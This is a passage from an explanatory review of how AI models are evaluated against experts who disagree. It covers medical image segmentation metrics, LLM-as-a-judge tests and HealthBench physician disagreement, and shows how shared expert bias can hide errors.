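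Karimijafarbigloo, Khosravi and colleagues (2026) compared their model with the probabilistic U-Net and the 2024 model D-Persona in *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation*. On LIDC-IDRI, with 50 masks per image, the energy distance was 0.105 for their model, 0.136 for D-Persona and 0.217 for the probabilistic U-Net. The order was the same on MRI scans of cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat (0.176, 0.198 and 0.353). They trained their model partly to minimise the energy distance, so some of its lead is expected.

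An ordinary U-Net trained on only one radiologist's masks, which always gave a single answer, scored as low as 0.244 on the lung scans, close to the probabilistic U-Net's 0.217. Much of a good score evidently comes from drawing accurate masks, and only part from drawing varied ones.

Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It reports an average Dice of 90.78% between the personalised masks and the four lung radiologists, 1.61 percentage points above D-Persona. But the four individual figures average 89.89%, which reduces the lead to 0.72 points. On the nasopharynx scans, the one-to-one Dice (82.65%) is higher than the best-match Dice (82.26%). This is impossible by the paper's own definitions, because requiring a different mask for each expert can only narrow the choice. Each "expert" in the lung data is also not necessarily one person. Twelve radiologists shared the work, four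 per scan, so the first set of masks may come from several of them.

Wu, Bhosale and colleagues compared models on three-dimensional scans and found that which model did best sometimes depended on the score. On ISBI 2015, one of their three datasets, the probabilistic U-Net had the highest best-match Dice (0.77, against 0.63 for their own model), but their model had the better energy distance (0.48 against 0.56). On the lung scans, nnU-Net, a standard network that gives a single answer, had a better energy distance than the probabilistic U-Net (0.47 against 0.55), because varied masks don't help much if they are inaccurate. The probabilistic U-Net's 0.55 is far from the 0.217 that Karimijafarbigloo and colleagues reported for two-dimensional images from the same collection, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

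Researchers don't always agree on whether a higher or lower score is better. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided QUBIQ images into regions where experts disagreed and regions where they agreed. On the prostate images, their model had the lowest energy distance of six models in the disputed regions (0.166) and the highest in the agreed regions (0.395, compared with 0.177 for the best model). They counted the high distance in the agreed regions as a strength, arguing that the model preserves variation that could be clinically relevant. But a higher energy distance always means a poorer match with the experts, and the same paper argues that diverse predictions in regions of high consensus can reduce reliability and trust.

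### Carrying uncertain labels into the reported accuracy

Most evaluations report accuracy instead of a distance between distributions. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a way to include expert disagreement in the accuracy. They used photographs of skin conditions for which several dermatologists had each ranked the likely diagnoses from 419 conditions. The usual method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place, and so on, then treats the condition with the most points as the truth.

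In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Hemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma 3.3 if tied conditions each count in full. Two programs each offered three possible diagnoses. Both get full marks because they included hemangioma, although only program B also included melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues instead treat the dermatologists' lists as limited evidence about how likely each condition is. Their method has three steps:

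1. A statistical model generates 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, all reasonably consistent with the lists.
2. The most probable condition in each set serves as the correct answer for that set.
3. The evaluator scores the program against all 1,000 answers and takes the average, called the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

In the example, program B scored 1.00 and program A scored 0.70, because melanoma was the most probable condition in many of the sets. With a different statistical model, the scores were 0.99 and 0.52. The result also depends on a setting for how much to trust the dermatologists. With complete trust, the method gives the ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues see no reliable way to choose the setting, so they report results for a range of values.

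At a medium setting, at least a quarter of the images had significant uncertainty about the correct answer. One program's accuracy on the same images varied by up to 4 percentage points, depending on which of the 1,000 sets of answers the researchers used. A program's lead of one or two points over another could therefore come from the labels alone. When the researchers required programs to find the two or three most probable conditions instead of only the first, the ranking of the four programs changed. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear.

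The method mainly captures uncertainty from having too few experts or unreliable ones. If a very large panel split 55% to 45% between two conditions, the method would assign a probability close to 1 that the first was correct, even though the photograph would still be ambiguous. Like the latent-truth models, it also assumes that the experts judge independently.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) builds on this work and points out that when the labels are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than a random guesser. Suppose dermatologists split evenly between two diagnoses and the evaluator uses one dermatologist's answer as the label. Another dermatologist will match it half the time, as often as a coin toss would. Accuracy on such cases measures almost nothing about skill, so it is better to report accuracy separately for cases where the experts agree.

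### One patient gets one treatment

For some questions of opinion, the aim may be to reproduce the spread of answers, which researchers call distributional pluralism. But a patient with a suspicious spot needs one decision. If a model matches the experts' distribution perfectly and a clinic uses one of its answers at random, the patient is no better off than with a random expert. If each expert is right 70% of the time, so is the model. A majority vote of five such experts would be right 84% of the time if their errors were independent.

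The most common answer isn't always the best decision either. Suppose missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of melanoma is above one in eleven, even if most dermatologists think the spot is harmless. The same reasoning can favour treating both A and B in the earlier example, if the tumour is certainly in one of them and the treatment does little harm. The energy distance gives that choice a poor score because it measures only resemblance to the experts' answers, not consequences.

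A distribution of expert answers can still inform decisions, but the share of experts who name a disease is not the probability that the patient has it. In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, an average of 21 dermatologists judged each of 804 images, 402 of melanomas and 402 of harmless moles, with every diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. By majority vote, they missed 141 of the melanomas and called 136 of the moles malignant. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined images that both neural networks and dermatologists tend to get wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the dermatologists' agreement with the correct label was 0.08 on these images and 0.61 on ordinary ones.

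A model that reproduced the dermatologists' answers exactly would also reproduce these mistakes, and its score would not reveal them. In the study of 804 images, a network trained and tested on the dermatologists' majority labels was 75.0% accurate, and one trained and tested on the biopsy results was 73.8% accurate. The scores were almost the same, even though the majority labels were wrong for about a third of the images.

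## How have these tests been carried over to language models?

Researchers increasingly use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for grading and labelling that people used to do, including rating summaries, flagging offensive comments and checking medical advice. Qualified people disagree on these tasks too, so evaluators have adapted the imaging tests to compare a model with a panel of people.

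The Dice coefficient doesn't work for a grade or a diagnosis, so the evaluator needs another measure of agreement. The evaluator usually checks whether two categories are the same, or how far apart two grades from 1 to 5 are. For free text, another program has to estimate how similar two passages are, and it makes mistakes.

Exact matches also become common when the answers are yes or no. Two radiologists almost never draw identical outlines, but two people who each answer yes at random 90% of the time will agree on about 82% of questions. A high agreement rate therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how common each answer is.

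### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human raters. It has five steps:

1. Leave out one expert and score how well the model's answer to each item matches the remaining experts' answers. For categories, the score is the share of them who gave the same answer.
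2. Score the left-out expert against the same remaining experts. Whoever has the higher score wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items the model wins, ρ(model), and the share the expert wins, ρ(expert). The model beats the expert if the data show that ρ(model) > ρ(expert) − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a stricter significance threshold because several tests give the model several chances to get lucky.
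5. Pass the model if it beats at least half of the experts.

Suppose three experts grade a summary 4, 4 and 2, and the model grades it 4. If we leave out the third expert, the model matches both remaining grades and the third expert matches neither, so the model wins. If we leave out the first expert instead, the remaining grades are 4 and 2, and the model ties with the first expert because both gave a 4.

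Suppose that over 100 items the model does better than an expert on 14, worse on 20 and equally well on 66. Then ρ(model) is 0.80 and ρ(expert) is 0.86, so the model is 0.06 behind. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers hired online. With an ε of 0.2 the model wins, because a model that was really 0.2 behind would do this well only about 1% of the time. The same answers would not be enough with an ε of 0.1, since a model that was really 0.1 behind would do this well about 25% of the time.

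As in the better tests of interchangeability, the burden of proof is on the model, but the allowance is generous. With 1,000 items, the test could count a model as beating an expert even if the expert did better on 30% of them and the model did better on only 15%. The allowance is largest when the model is compared with experts, because experts are expensive, but mistakes on expert tasks can have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues mention the consequences of mistakes as something to consider, although their rule of thumb sets the allowance by the type of rater alone.

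They tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024: two versions each of Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, and the smaller open models Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The table shows how many models passed with plain instructions. The open models could not process images, so the two image tasks included only the other four.

| Dataset | Task | Raters | ε | Models that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
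| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | Questions about climate articles | Trained | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in photographs | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| WAX | How two words are related | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of instructions to a chatbot | Trained | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
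| LGBTeen | Chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot conversations is better | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | Experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |

Models did worst against experts, despite the larger allowance. When the researchers added four worked examples to the instructions, two models passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed. Results also varied within a dataset. On the skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

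Whether a model passed depended heavily on ε, so a published pass means little without the ε used. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four of the models, nearly all of them passed on nearly every dataset with an ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with an ε below 0.05.

Ties can also let a poor model pass. When SummEval's experts rated whether summaries were consistent with their sources, they gave the top mark 89% of the time. Mistral also gave mostly top marks and won or tied 87% of its comparisons, against about 45% for the other models. Yet across the whole dataset, its grades had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model always giving the top mark would pass, and suggest giving more weight to items with rarer answers.

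They also argue that a model is unlikely to pass if the raters are noisy or answer at random. That holds only when the study or the allowance, ε, is small. Suppose three experts and a model all answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. On average, the model ties with the left-out expert on 75% of the questions, and each does better than the other on 12.5%. With 100 questions and an ε of 0.2, the model would almost always pass. Evaluators should therefore check that the experts agree more often than they would by chance before running the test.

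To compare models, Calderon and colleagues average ρ(model) over the experts. They prove that a model gets the maximum of 1 by always giving the panel's majority answer or, for numerical answers, its mean. As an example with categories, suppose three of five experts answer A, two answer B, and the model answers A. If the left-out expert answered B, the model matches three of the remaining four and the expert matches one. If the left-out expert answered A, they tie, so the model never does worse than the expert.

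The ideal model on this measure therefore shows none of the panel's spread and never gives a minority answer, which is the opposite of what the energy distance rewards. The measure suits tasks where disagreement is mostly error, but not tasks such as spotting hate speech, where a single rater may notice something the others miss. For tasks of the second kind, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to minority raters or to items that one of them flagged.

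### Replacing one member of a crowd

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, measured how replacing a person with a model changes the agreement of the whole group. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers calculated it for a group of people, then replaced each person in turn with the model and recalculated it. The model passes if the average change is demonstrably smaller than a margin. They based the margin on the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people rating the same items, which is a better justification than most margins have.

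He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on the truthfulness of political statements. For films, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed (p = 0.004). For political statements, alpha was 0.098 for the people alone and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed (p = 0.155). They attribute the failure to fact-checking being harder than rating films.

The numbers don't really support that explanation. On the political statements, replacing a person with random answers lowered alpha only to 0.090, a change well within the average margin of 0.034. The group had 43 people, so alpha hardly depended on who or what replaced one of them. The margin also varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.030), and almost any model can fail a run with a tiny margin.

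The film result also has a problem, because the researchers resampled the items hundreds of times and their test treats each resample as a new observation. Adding resamples therefore tends to lower the p-value of a model that is within the margin, even with no new ratings, and the p-values for films did tend to fall as the number of resamples rose. The p-values deserve little weight, but alpha before and after the replacement is still worth reporting, preferably next to the result for random answers.

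### How many raters is a model worth?

A manager choosing between a model and a team of people may want more than a pass or fail result. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) expresses a model's performance as an equivalent number of human raters. They now call this measure rater equivalence, but it was originally called survey equivalence.

The evaluator sets aside one rater's answers as the target and draws panels of different sizes from the remaining raters. Software combines each panel's answers into a prediction of the target rater's answer. The power curve plots the panels' scores against their size, and larger panels usually score higher. The model predicts the same target, and its rater equivalence is the panel size at which the power curve reaches the model's score.

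The method of combining answers matters because a poor one lowers the panels' scores, which makes the model look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues learn the method from the other items. For example, if another rater said yes on 90% of the items where a panel gave two yeses and a no, then a panel with those answers predicts a 90% chance of yes. They prove that with enough items no other method gets a higher score, if the scoring rule rewards honest probabilities.

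They applied the measure to three earlier studies:

- A program that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 raters after an adjustment to its probabilities, and 4.24 before it. The estimate is imprecise because the power curve is nearly flat at that size.
- A program that judges the credibility of news events was worth 0.48 raters. Asking one person about 48% of the events, and using the average for the rest, would be just as informative.
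- Reddit votes were worth 2.39 raters for predicting which of two images people prefer, even though most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes. With a cruder way of combining the raters' answers, the figure was 11.41.

The news program's developers had reported precision and recall between 50% and 75%. Readers could not tell from these figures that the program's judgments were worth less than one person's.

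Resnick and colleagues also advise against using a majority vote to score a model when the raters' opinions are themselves the standard. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment offensive. A model that calls it offensive agrees with 60% of them, but its expected score is 65% against the majority vote of three random raters and nearly 100% against that of a very large panel. Scoring the model against each rater separately and averaging the scores gives the correct 60%.

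They recommend the same approach if a true answer exists but mistakes on obvious cases are worse than mistakes on borderline ones. If a true answer exists and all mistakes are equally bad, they show that no panel size is guaranteed to rank two models correctly and that a larger panel can do worse than a single rater. They therefore advise evaluators to find the true answer for at least a sample of cases.

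### Diagnoses in the doctors' own words

Counting matches is harder when doctors write diagnoses in their own words. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave 360 doctor-patient dialogues to seven physicians and eight language models. Each physician and model listed three possible diagnoses per dialogue.

The researchers trained a program on pairs of phrases labelled by medical experts to decide whether two phrases name the same diagnosis. It was 98% accurate on 1,469 test pairs, but its precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.90 imply that only about one pair in ten was a match, so always answering "different" would have been about 90% accurate. About one in 11 of the matches it reported was wrong. One of the paper's examples matches pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

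From these matches, Kopanichuk and colleagues calculate two measures of agreement between two lists of diagnoses. Precision, P, is the share of all possible pairings between the lists that match. Recall, R, is the share of dialogues with at least one match. They then compare the model's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another. For recall, the formula is

RRAD = [(1 − H) · max R(M, Eᵢ) + H · mean R(M, Eᵢ)] / [(1 − H) · min R(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) + H · mean R(Eᵢ, Eⱼ)]

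where M is the model, Eᵢ and Eⱼ are physicians, and H is a "hardness" setting from 0 to 1. RPAD is the same formula with precision in place of recall. When H is 1, the formula is the Williams index with a new measure of similarity. When H is 0, it compares the model's best agreement with any physician to the worst agreement between two physicians.

Suppose the three pairs among three physicians have recalls of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and the model's recalls with the three physicians are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. With H at 1, the score is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, and the model falls short. With H at 0, the score is 0.45/0.40, or 1.13, and the model passes. The test with H at 0 gets easier to pass as the panel grows, because a larger panel is more likely to include two physicians who rarely agree.

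With H set to 1 and three diagnoses per dialogue, six of the eight models scored above 1. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest at 1.16, followed by GPT-4o at 1.13. Kopanichuk and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3 "reliably outperforms experts" on this measure. The score shows only that the model's diagnoses were closer to the physicians' diagnoses than those were to one another, which can happen if a model usually names the most common diagnosis. In half of the dialogues, an expert had played a patient with a disease chosen in advance, so comparing the answers with that disease would have tested more directly who was right.

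### What physicians disagree about in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well chatbots answer health questions. Physicians wrote criteria for a good response, and an automatic grader, the language model GPT-4.1, decides whether each response meets them. OpenAI also asked physicians to judge some of the same responses. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as agreement between physicians. The grader's macro F1 score, which is the average of the Dice formula applied separately to the "met" and "not met" labels, was 0.709.

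By the interchangeability standard, the grader could therefore replace a physician. But that standard is only as reliable as the physicians' agreement, so it matters why they disagree.

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a chatbot's response and one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree on 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

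The researchers then divided the variance of the "met" and "not met" labels by source. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for 2.4%, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between responses that physicians agreed about, since one response may clearly meet a criterion and another clearly miss it. A rough calculation separates the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two physicians' ratings have a variance of 0.5 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. About 22% of pairs disagreed, so the average variance within a case was about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. After subtracting the part due to strictness, disagreement about the same case accounts for about 58 of the 81.8 percentage points. Most of the other 23 or so come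 from differences between responses.

It was hard to predict which cases the physicians would dispute. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, and no two medical specialties differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Excluding seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so recruiting more uniform graders would hardly reduce disagreement. A model that used features such as response length did only slightly better than guessing, and one that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better at all.

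### Missing information and medical ambiguity

The most useful result comes from a subset of 8,526 cases. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
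| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information was associated with twice as much disagreement among the physicians, while genuine medical ambiguity made almost no difference. The physicians were grading responses rather than making diagnoses, so two who would treat a patient differently could still agree that a response explained the uncertainty well.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but that figure understates the effect. If the cases with missing information had the same disagreement rate as those with no uncertainty, the overall rate in this subset would fall by almost a third, from 19% to 13%.

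It is less clear whether adding the information would achieve this, because the conversations being compared have different criteria. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, in the group of cases about whether a response should seek more context. Physicians may simply differ over when a chatbot should ask a question. A direct test would add the missing facts to some conversations and have physicians grade the responses again.

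### Is physicians' agreement a ceiling?

Borgohain and Mariathas describe physicians' disagreement as a structural ceiling on performance. Disagreement does limit how often an automated grader can agree with physicians, but that limit is higher than the rate at which physicians agree with one another. Suppose two physicians each give the typical answer 85% of the time and err independently. On yes-or-no questions, they agree with each other 74.5% of the time, but an automated grader that always gave the typical answer would agree with each of them 85% of the time. In HealthBench, where two physicians graded most cases, an automated grader could at best match both when they agree and one when they split. That would be about 89% agreement, compared with 77.5% between the physicians. An automated grader that matches the physicians' own rate may therefore still have room to improve.

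The ceiling can also rise if missing facts cause some of the disagreement. Better-written conversations would then bring the physicians closer together, and a grader that only matches their current agreement might no longer pass. An evaluator who attributes the current disagreement to medicine itself could accept errors caused by a badly written test.

Some of the spread may arise because the same physician would grade the same case differently a second time. No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, so the data cannot show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examining borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are even half as inconsistent, averaging several grades per case would give a much more stable standard.

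### How many raters does an item need?

In HealthBench, 94% of the cases have exactly two graders, so there are few grades per case to average. Nearly every dispute is one against one, which is weak evidence of how a larger group would divide. Two physicians chosen at random will disagree half the time on a case that splits the profession evenly, but also 18% of the time on a case where 90% of physicians agree.

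Google researchers studied how best to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes their simulator, which was based on real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. They used it to compare two models, one better by design, with between 100 and 50,000 items and between one and 500 raters per item. They looked for the combinations that most reliably detected the difference.

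They found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. The best balance between items and raters depends on the measure. Adding items helps more if a model only has to match the majority answer, while adding raters per item is better if it has to match the whole distribution of answers. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough for a reproducible result, but a poor balance could give unreliable results even with more ratings.

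Ten physicians grading 100 responses each would produce 1,000 judgements, less than 2% of the number in HealthBench. The simulations used ratings of social media posts and chatbot conversations, not medical judgements, so the best numbers for physicians may differ. But HealthBench's 60,896 judgements would have been enough for ten physicians to grade each of about 6,000 cases, which would have shown where physicians were almost evenly split and where one grader disagreed with the rest.

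## How do these methods fail when the experts are biased?

Having more physicians grade each HealthBench case would show where physicians disagree, but not where most of them make the same mistake. The other tests described so far also can't detect mistakes that most experts share, because they compare the AI only with the experts and the experts only with one another.

An expert has an individual bias if they tend to err in a way that the others don't. A panel has a shared bias if all or most of its members err in the same direction. Comparing experts reveals individual bias. If one radiologist's volumes average 4 millilitres more than a colleague's on the same tumours, at least one of them must be wrong, although the comparison doesn't show which. If both radiologists' volumes are 4 millilitres too low, they agree with each other, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

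### A panel that reads 3 millilitres too low

Suppose several experts measure the volume of a tumour, and each reading has four parts:

reading = truth + shared bias + individual bias + noise

Subtracting one expert's reading from another's cancels the truth and the shared bias, leaving only the individual biases and noise. If each has a variance of 1, an expert's readings have a variance of 2 around the experts' average. The mean squared difference between two experts is then 2 + 2 = 4, however large the shared bias is.

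For a machine and an expert, the formula is

mean squared difference = (machine's bias − shared bias)² + machine's noise variance + 2

Only the difference between the experts' shared bias and the machine's bias matters. Suppose the experts underestimate tumour volume by 3 millilitres on average, a shared bias of −3. The table compares another expert with four machines that have no noise.

| Who gives the reading | Mean squared difference from an expert | Mean squared error against the truth |
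| --- | --- | --- |
| Another expert | 4 | 11 |
| Machine that is always right | 11 | 0 |
| Machine that reads 1.5 ml too low | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| Machine that copies the experts' average, 3 ml too low | 2 | 9 |
| Machine that reads 4.2 ml too low | 3.44 | 17.64 |

A test of interchangeability with no margin would pass any machine that differs from the experts by 4 or less. It would fail the two most accurate machines and pass the other two, including one that is less accurate than the experts. The machine that copies the experts' average would look better than any expert.

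Checking whether answers fall inside the experts' range doesn't help. If the readings follow a normal distribution, the correct machine's answers would fall inside the range of four experts in only about 7% of cases, compared with 60% for another expert and 88% for the machine that copies the experts' average.

A larger panel can make a biased estimate look more certain. The average estimate from 100 such experts has a standard error of 0.14 millilitres, so its 95% interval extends only about 0.3 millilitres on either side of a value that is 3 millilitres too low.

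This is a practical problem because developers usually train segmentation programs on experts' outlines. A program trained on biased outlines will tend to reproduce the bias, and will then score higher for it when tested against similar experts.

### Latent-truth models make the same mistake

Latent-truth models estimate the truth from the raters' answers alone. If Warfield and colleagues' model for measurements used only these experts' readings, its estimates of the true volumes would be about 3 millilitres too low, so the correct machine would seem to have a bias of about +3 millilitres.

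STAPLE, the version for outlines, has the same problem. Suppose a tumour covers 1,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image. Three experts all mark the same 700 pixels in the middle and leave out the rim, so their true sensitivity is 0.70, while a program marks exactly the 1,000 tumour pixels. If STAPLE starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99 for all four raters, it gives each rim pixel a probability of less than 1 in 100,000 of being tumour. It then rates the experts as almost perfect and lowers the program's specificity to 0.97 because it counts the 300 rim pixels as false alarms.

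### Prostate tumours compared with the removed tissue

Radiologists outline prostate tumours on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. When a surgeon later removes the prostate, a pathologist can examine the tissue and see where the cancer actually was.

Priester, Natarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Underestimation of Prostate Cancer Geometry*, compared radiologists' outlines of tumours with the removed tissue in 114 men. They 3D-printed a mould of each man's prostate from his scan and sliced the removed organ inside it, so that the slices lined up with the images. A pathologist who had not seen the MRI findings outlined the cancer in the tissue. The radiologists had found 118 of the 222 tumours. Those 118 averaged 2.5 cubic centimetres in the tissue but 0.8 in the radiologists' outlines, and 80% of their volume lay outside the outlines.

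An error of scale can't explain this, because the removed prostates were only 7% larger on average than the scans had predicted. The task may explain part of it, since, as Priester and colleagues point out, guidelines for reading these scans were designed to grade suspicion and guide biopsies, not to trace a tumour's full extent. Only one radiologist read each scan, so the study can't show how well radiologists agreed.

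In *Accuracy of tumor segmentation from multi-parametric prostate MRI and 18F-choline PET/CT* (Piert, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), two specialists independently outlined the same tumours. They knew the biopsy results and were asked to mark the target for treatment. In the nine men whose tumours they found, their outlines averaged 0.59 and 0.50 millilitres, while the tumours averaged 2.06. The specialists' averages differed by only 0.09 millilitres, but both were about 1.5 millilitres too low. An evaluator without the tissue measurements would have seen only the small difference between the specialists.

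The outlines overlapped less well. The Dice coefficient was 0.41 between the two specialists. Against the tissue, it was 0.35 for one specialist and 0.30 for the other. A program that drew every tumour exactly as the pathologist found it would therefore have an average Dice of about 0.33 with the specialists. Its Williams index would be 0.79, so it would appear to agree with the specialists less than they agreed with each other. With only nine tumours, the difference in Dice could be due to chance.

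The underestimate of volume is much better established:

- In *Isotropic Expansion of the Intraprostatic Gross Tumor Volume of Primary Prostate Cancer*, two experts agreed on each outline together, and still drew the tumour too small in 19 of 22 patients.
- *Preoperative imaging accuracy in size determination of prostate cancer* found that MRI underestimated tumour size in 87 of 106 men.
- In *A Comparative Study of Multiparametric MRI Sequences in Measuring Prostate Cancer*, the median volume in 72 men was 1.97 cubic centimetres in the tissue and between 0.68 and 0.98 on four types of MRI image.

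The size of the error is less certain. The review *Use of Imaging to Optimise Prostate Cancer Tumour Volume Assessment* gives a range of 4% to 97% across studies and notes that preparing the tissue can distort the comparison. However, tissue usually shrinks during preparation, which would make the radiologists' error look smaller than it is.

The bias probably arises partly because cancer blends into healthy tissue at its edges and doesn't show up clearly on the scan. If so, better radiologists would not remove the bias, because they would be looking at the same images.

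### Knee X-rays compared with patients' pain

Experts can also share a bias because they use the same grading system. Doctors use the five-level Kellgren and Lawrence scale to grade knee arthritis on X-rays. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, and some researchers have suggested that the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) describes a neural network that the computer scientist Jure Leskovec and colleagues trained on X-rays from a study of more than 4,000 patients. They trained it mainly to predict the pain patients reported rather than the grade radiologists gave. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The standard grade accounted for 9% of this gap and the network's score for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained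 information about pain that the grade leaves out. Leskovec says the grade dates from the 1950s and is based on a population that was not very diverse.

Two radiologists who applied the same grading scale perfectly would agree on every knee, but their grades would both omit any information the scale doesn't capture. A network that reproduced those grades would omit it too, and would still pass any test of agreement with the radiologists.

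More than half of the gap remained unexplained, so Leskovec's conclusion that "the pain is in the knee" is too strong. The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain among all patients, compared with 10% for the grade. Pain is also not a direct measure of joint damage, so the study doesn't show that surgery would help the patients whose knees the network rated worse than radiologists did.

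The choice of training patients also mattered. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, the network accounted for about 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on diverse samples of the same size.

### How the choice of experts hides a bias

Whether a bias is individual or shared depends on who is on the panel. Suppose three quarters of the variance in individual bias in the earlier example comes from where experts trained, and the rest from personal habit. If the whole panel trained at one school, they all share that school's bias. The mean squared difference between two panel members falls from 4 to 2 × (0.25 + 1) = 2.5, so the panel looks more reliable. The mean squared difference between a panel member and an equally accurate expert from another school would still be 4, so that expert would fail the test.

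Radiation oncologists and radiologists differed so much on pancreatic tumours that a program matching one specialty would probably have failed when judged against the other.

Choosing experts by prestige can narrow a panel. *Position* (2026), which argues that people construct every ground truth, notes that elite hospitals may seem to provide the best ground truth. Their doctors may well be more skilled, but a panel drawn only from these hospitals could also share the same habits.

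The permitted answers can also introduce a bias. *Position* gives the example of a dataset whose labels, "edible" and "poisonous", no longer show which items had unknown edibility. A machine could match those labels perfectly and still be wrong to treat the unknown cases as settled.

### Experts who edit a machine's draft

Editing an outline drawn by a program is faster than drawing one from scratch, but the edited outline tends to stay close to the original, which is called anchoring.

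Suppose the experts have no shared bias, and the rest of the earlier example stays the same. One program overestimates every tumour's volume by 2 millilitres and provides the drafts. Each expert moves the draft only a quarter of the way towards the answer they would have given alone. A rival program, which did not produce the drafts, is always right. The table gives the mean squared differences.

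| Comparison | Experts work from scratch | Experts edit the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert with expert | 4 | 0.25 |
| Program that made the drafts, with an expert | 6 | 0.375 |
| Correct rival, with an expert | 2 | 2.375 |

When experts edit a program's drafts, they seem to agree with each other far more than they really do, and the ranking of the programs reverses. The program that made the drafts can also meet a fixed margin more easily, because its excess over the experts' disagreement with each other falls from 2 to 0.125.

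In the CURVAS challenge, one team's program and the radiologists' starting outlines both came from TotalSegmentator. The challenge can't show how much this helped that team, because the radiologists did not also draw the organs from scratch.

The simplest safeguard is to have experts answer the test cases before they see any AI output. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* reused results from a mammogram screening programme, but included only the roughly 200,000 cases that doctors had read without AI assistance.

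### The outvoted specialist

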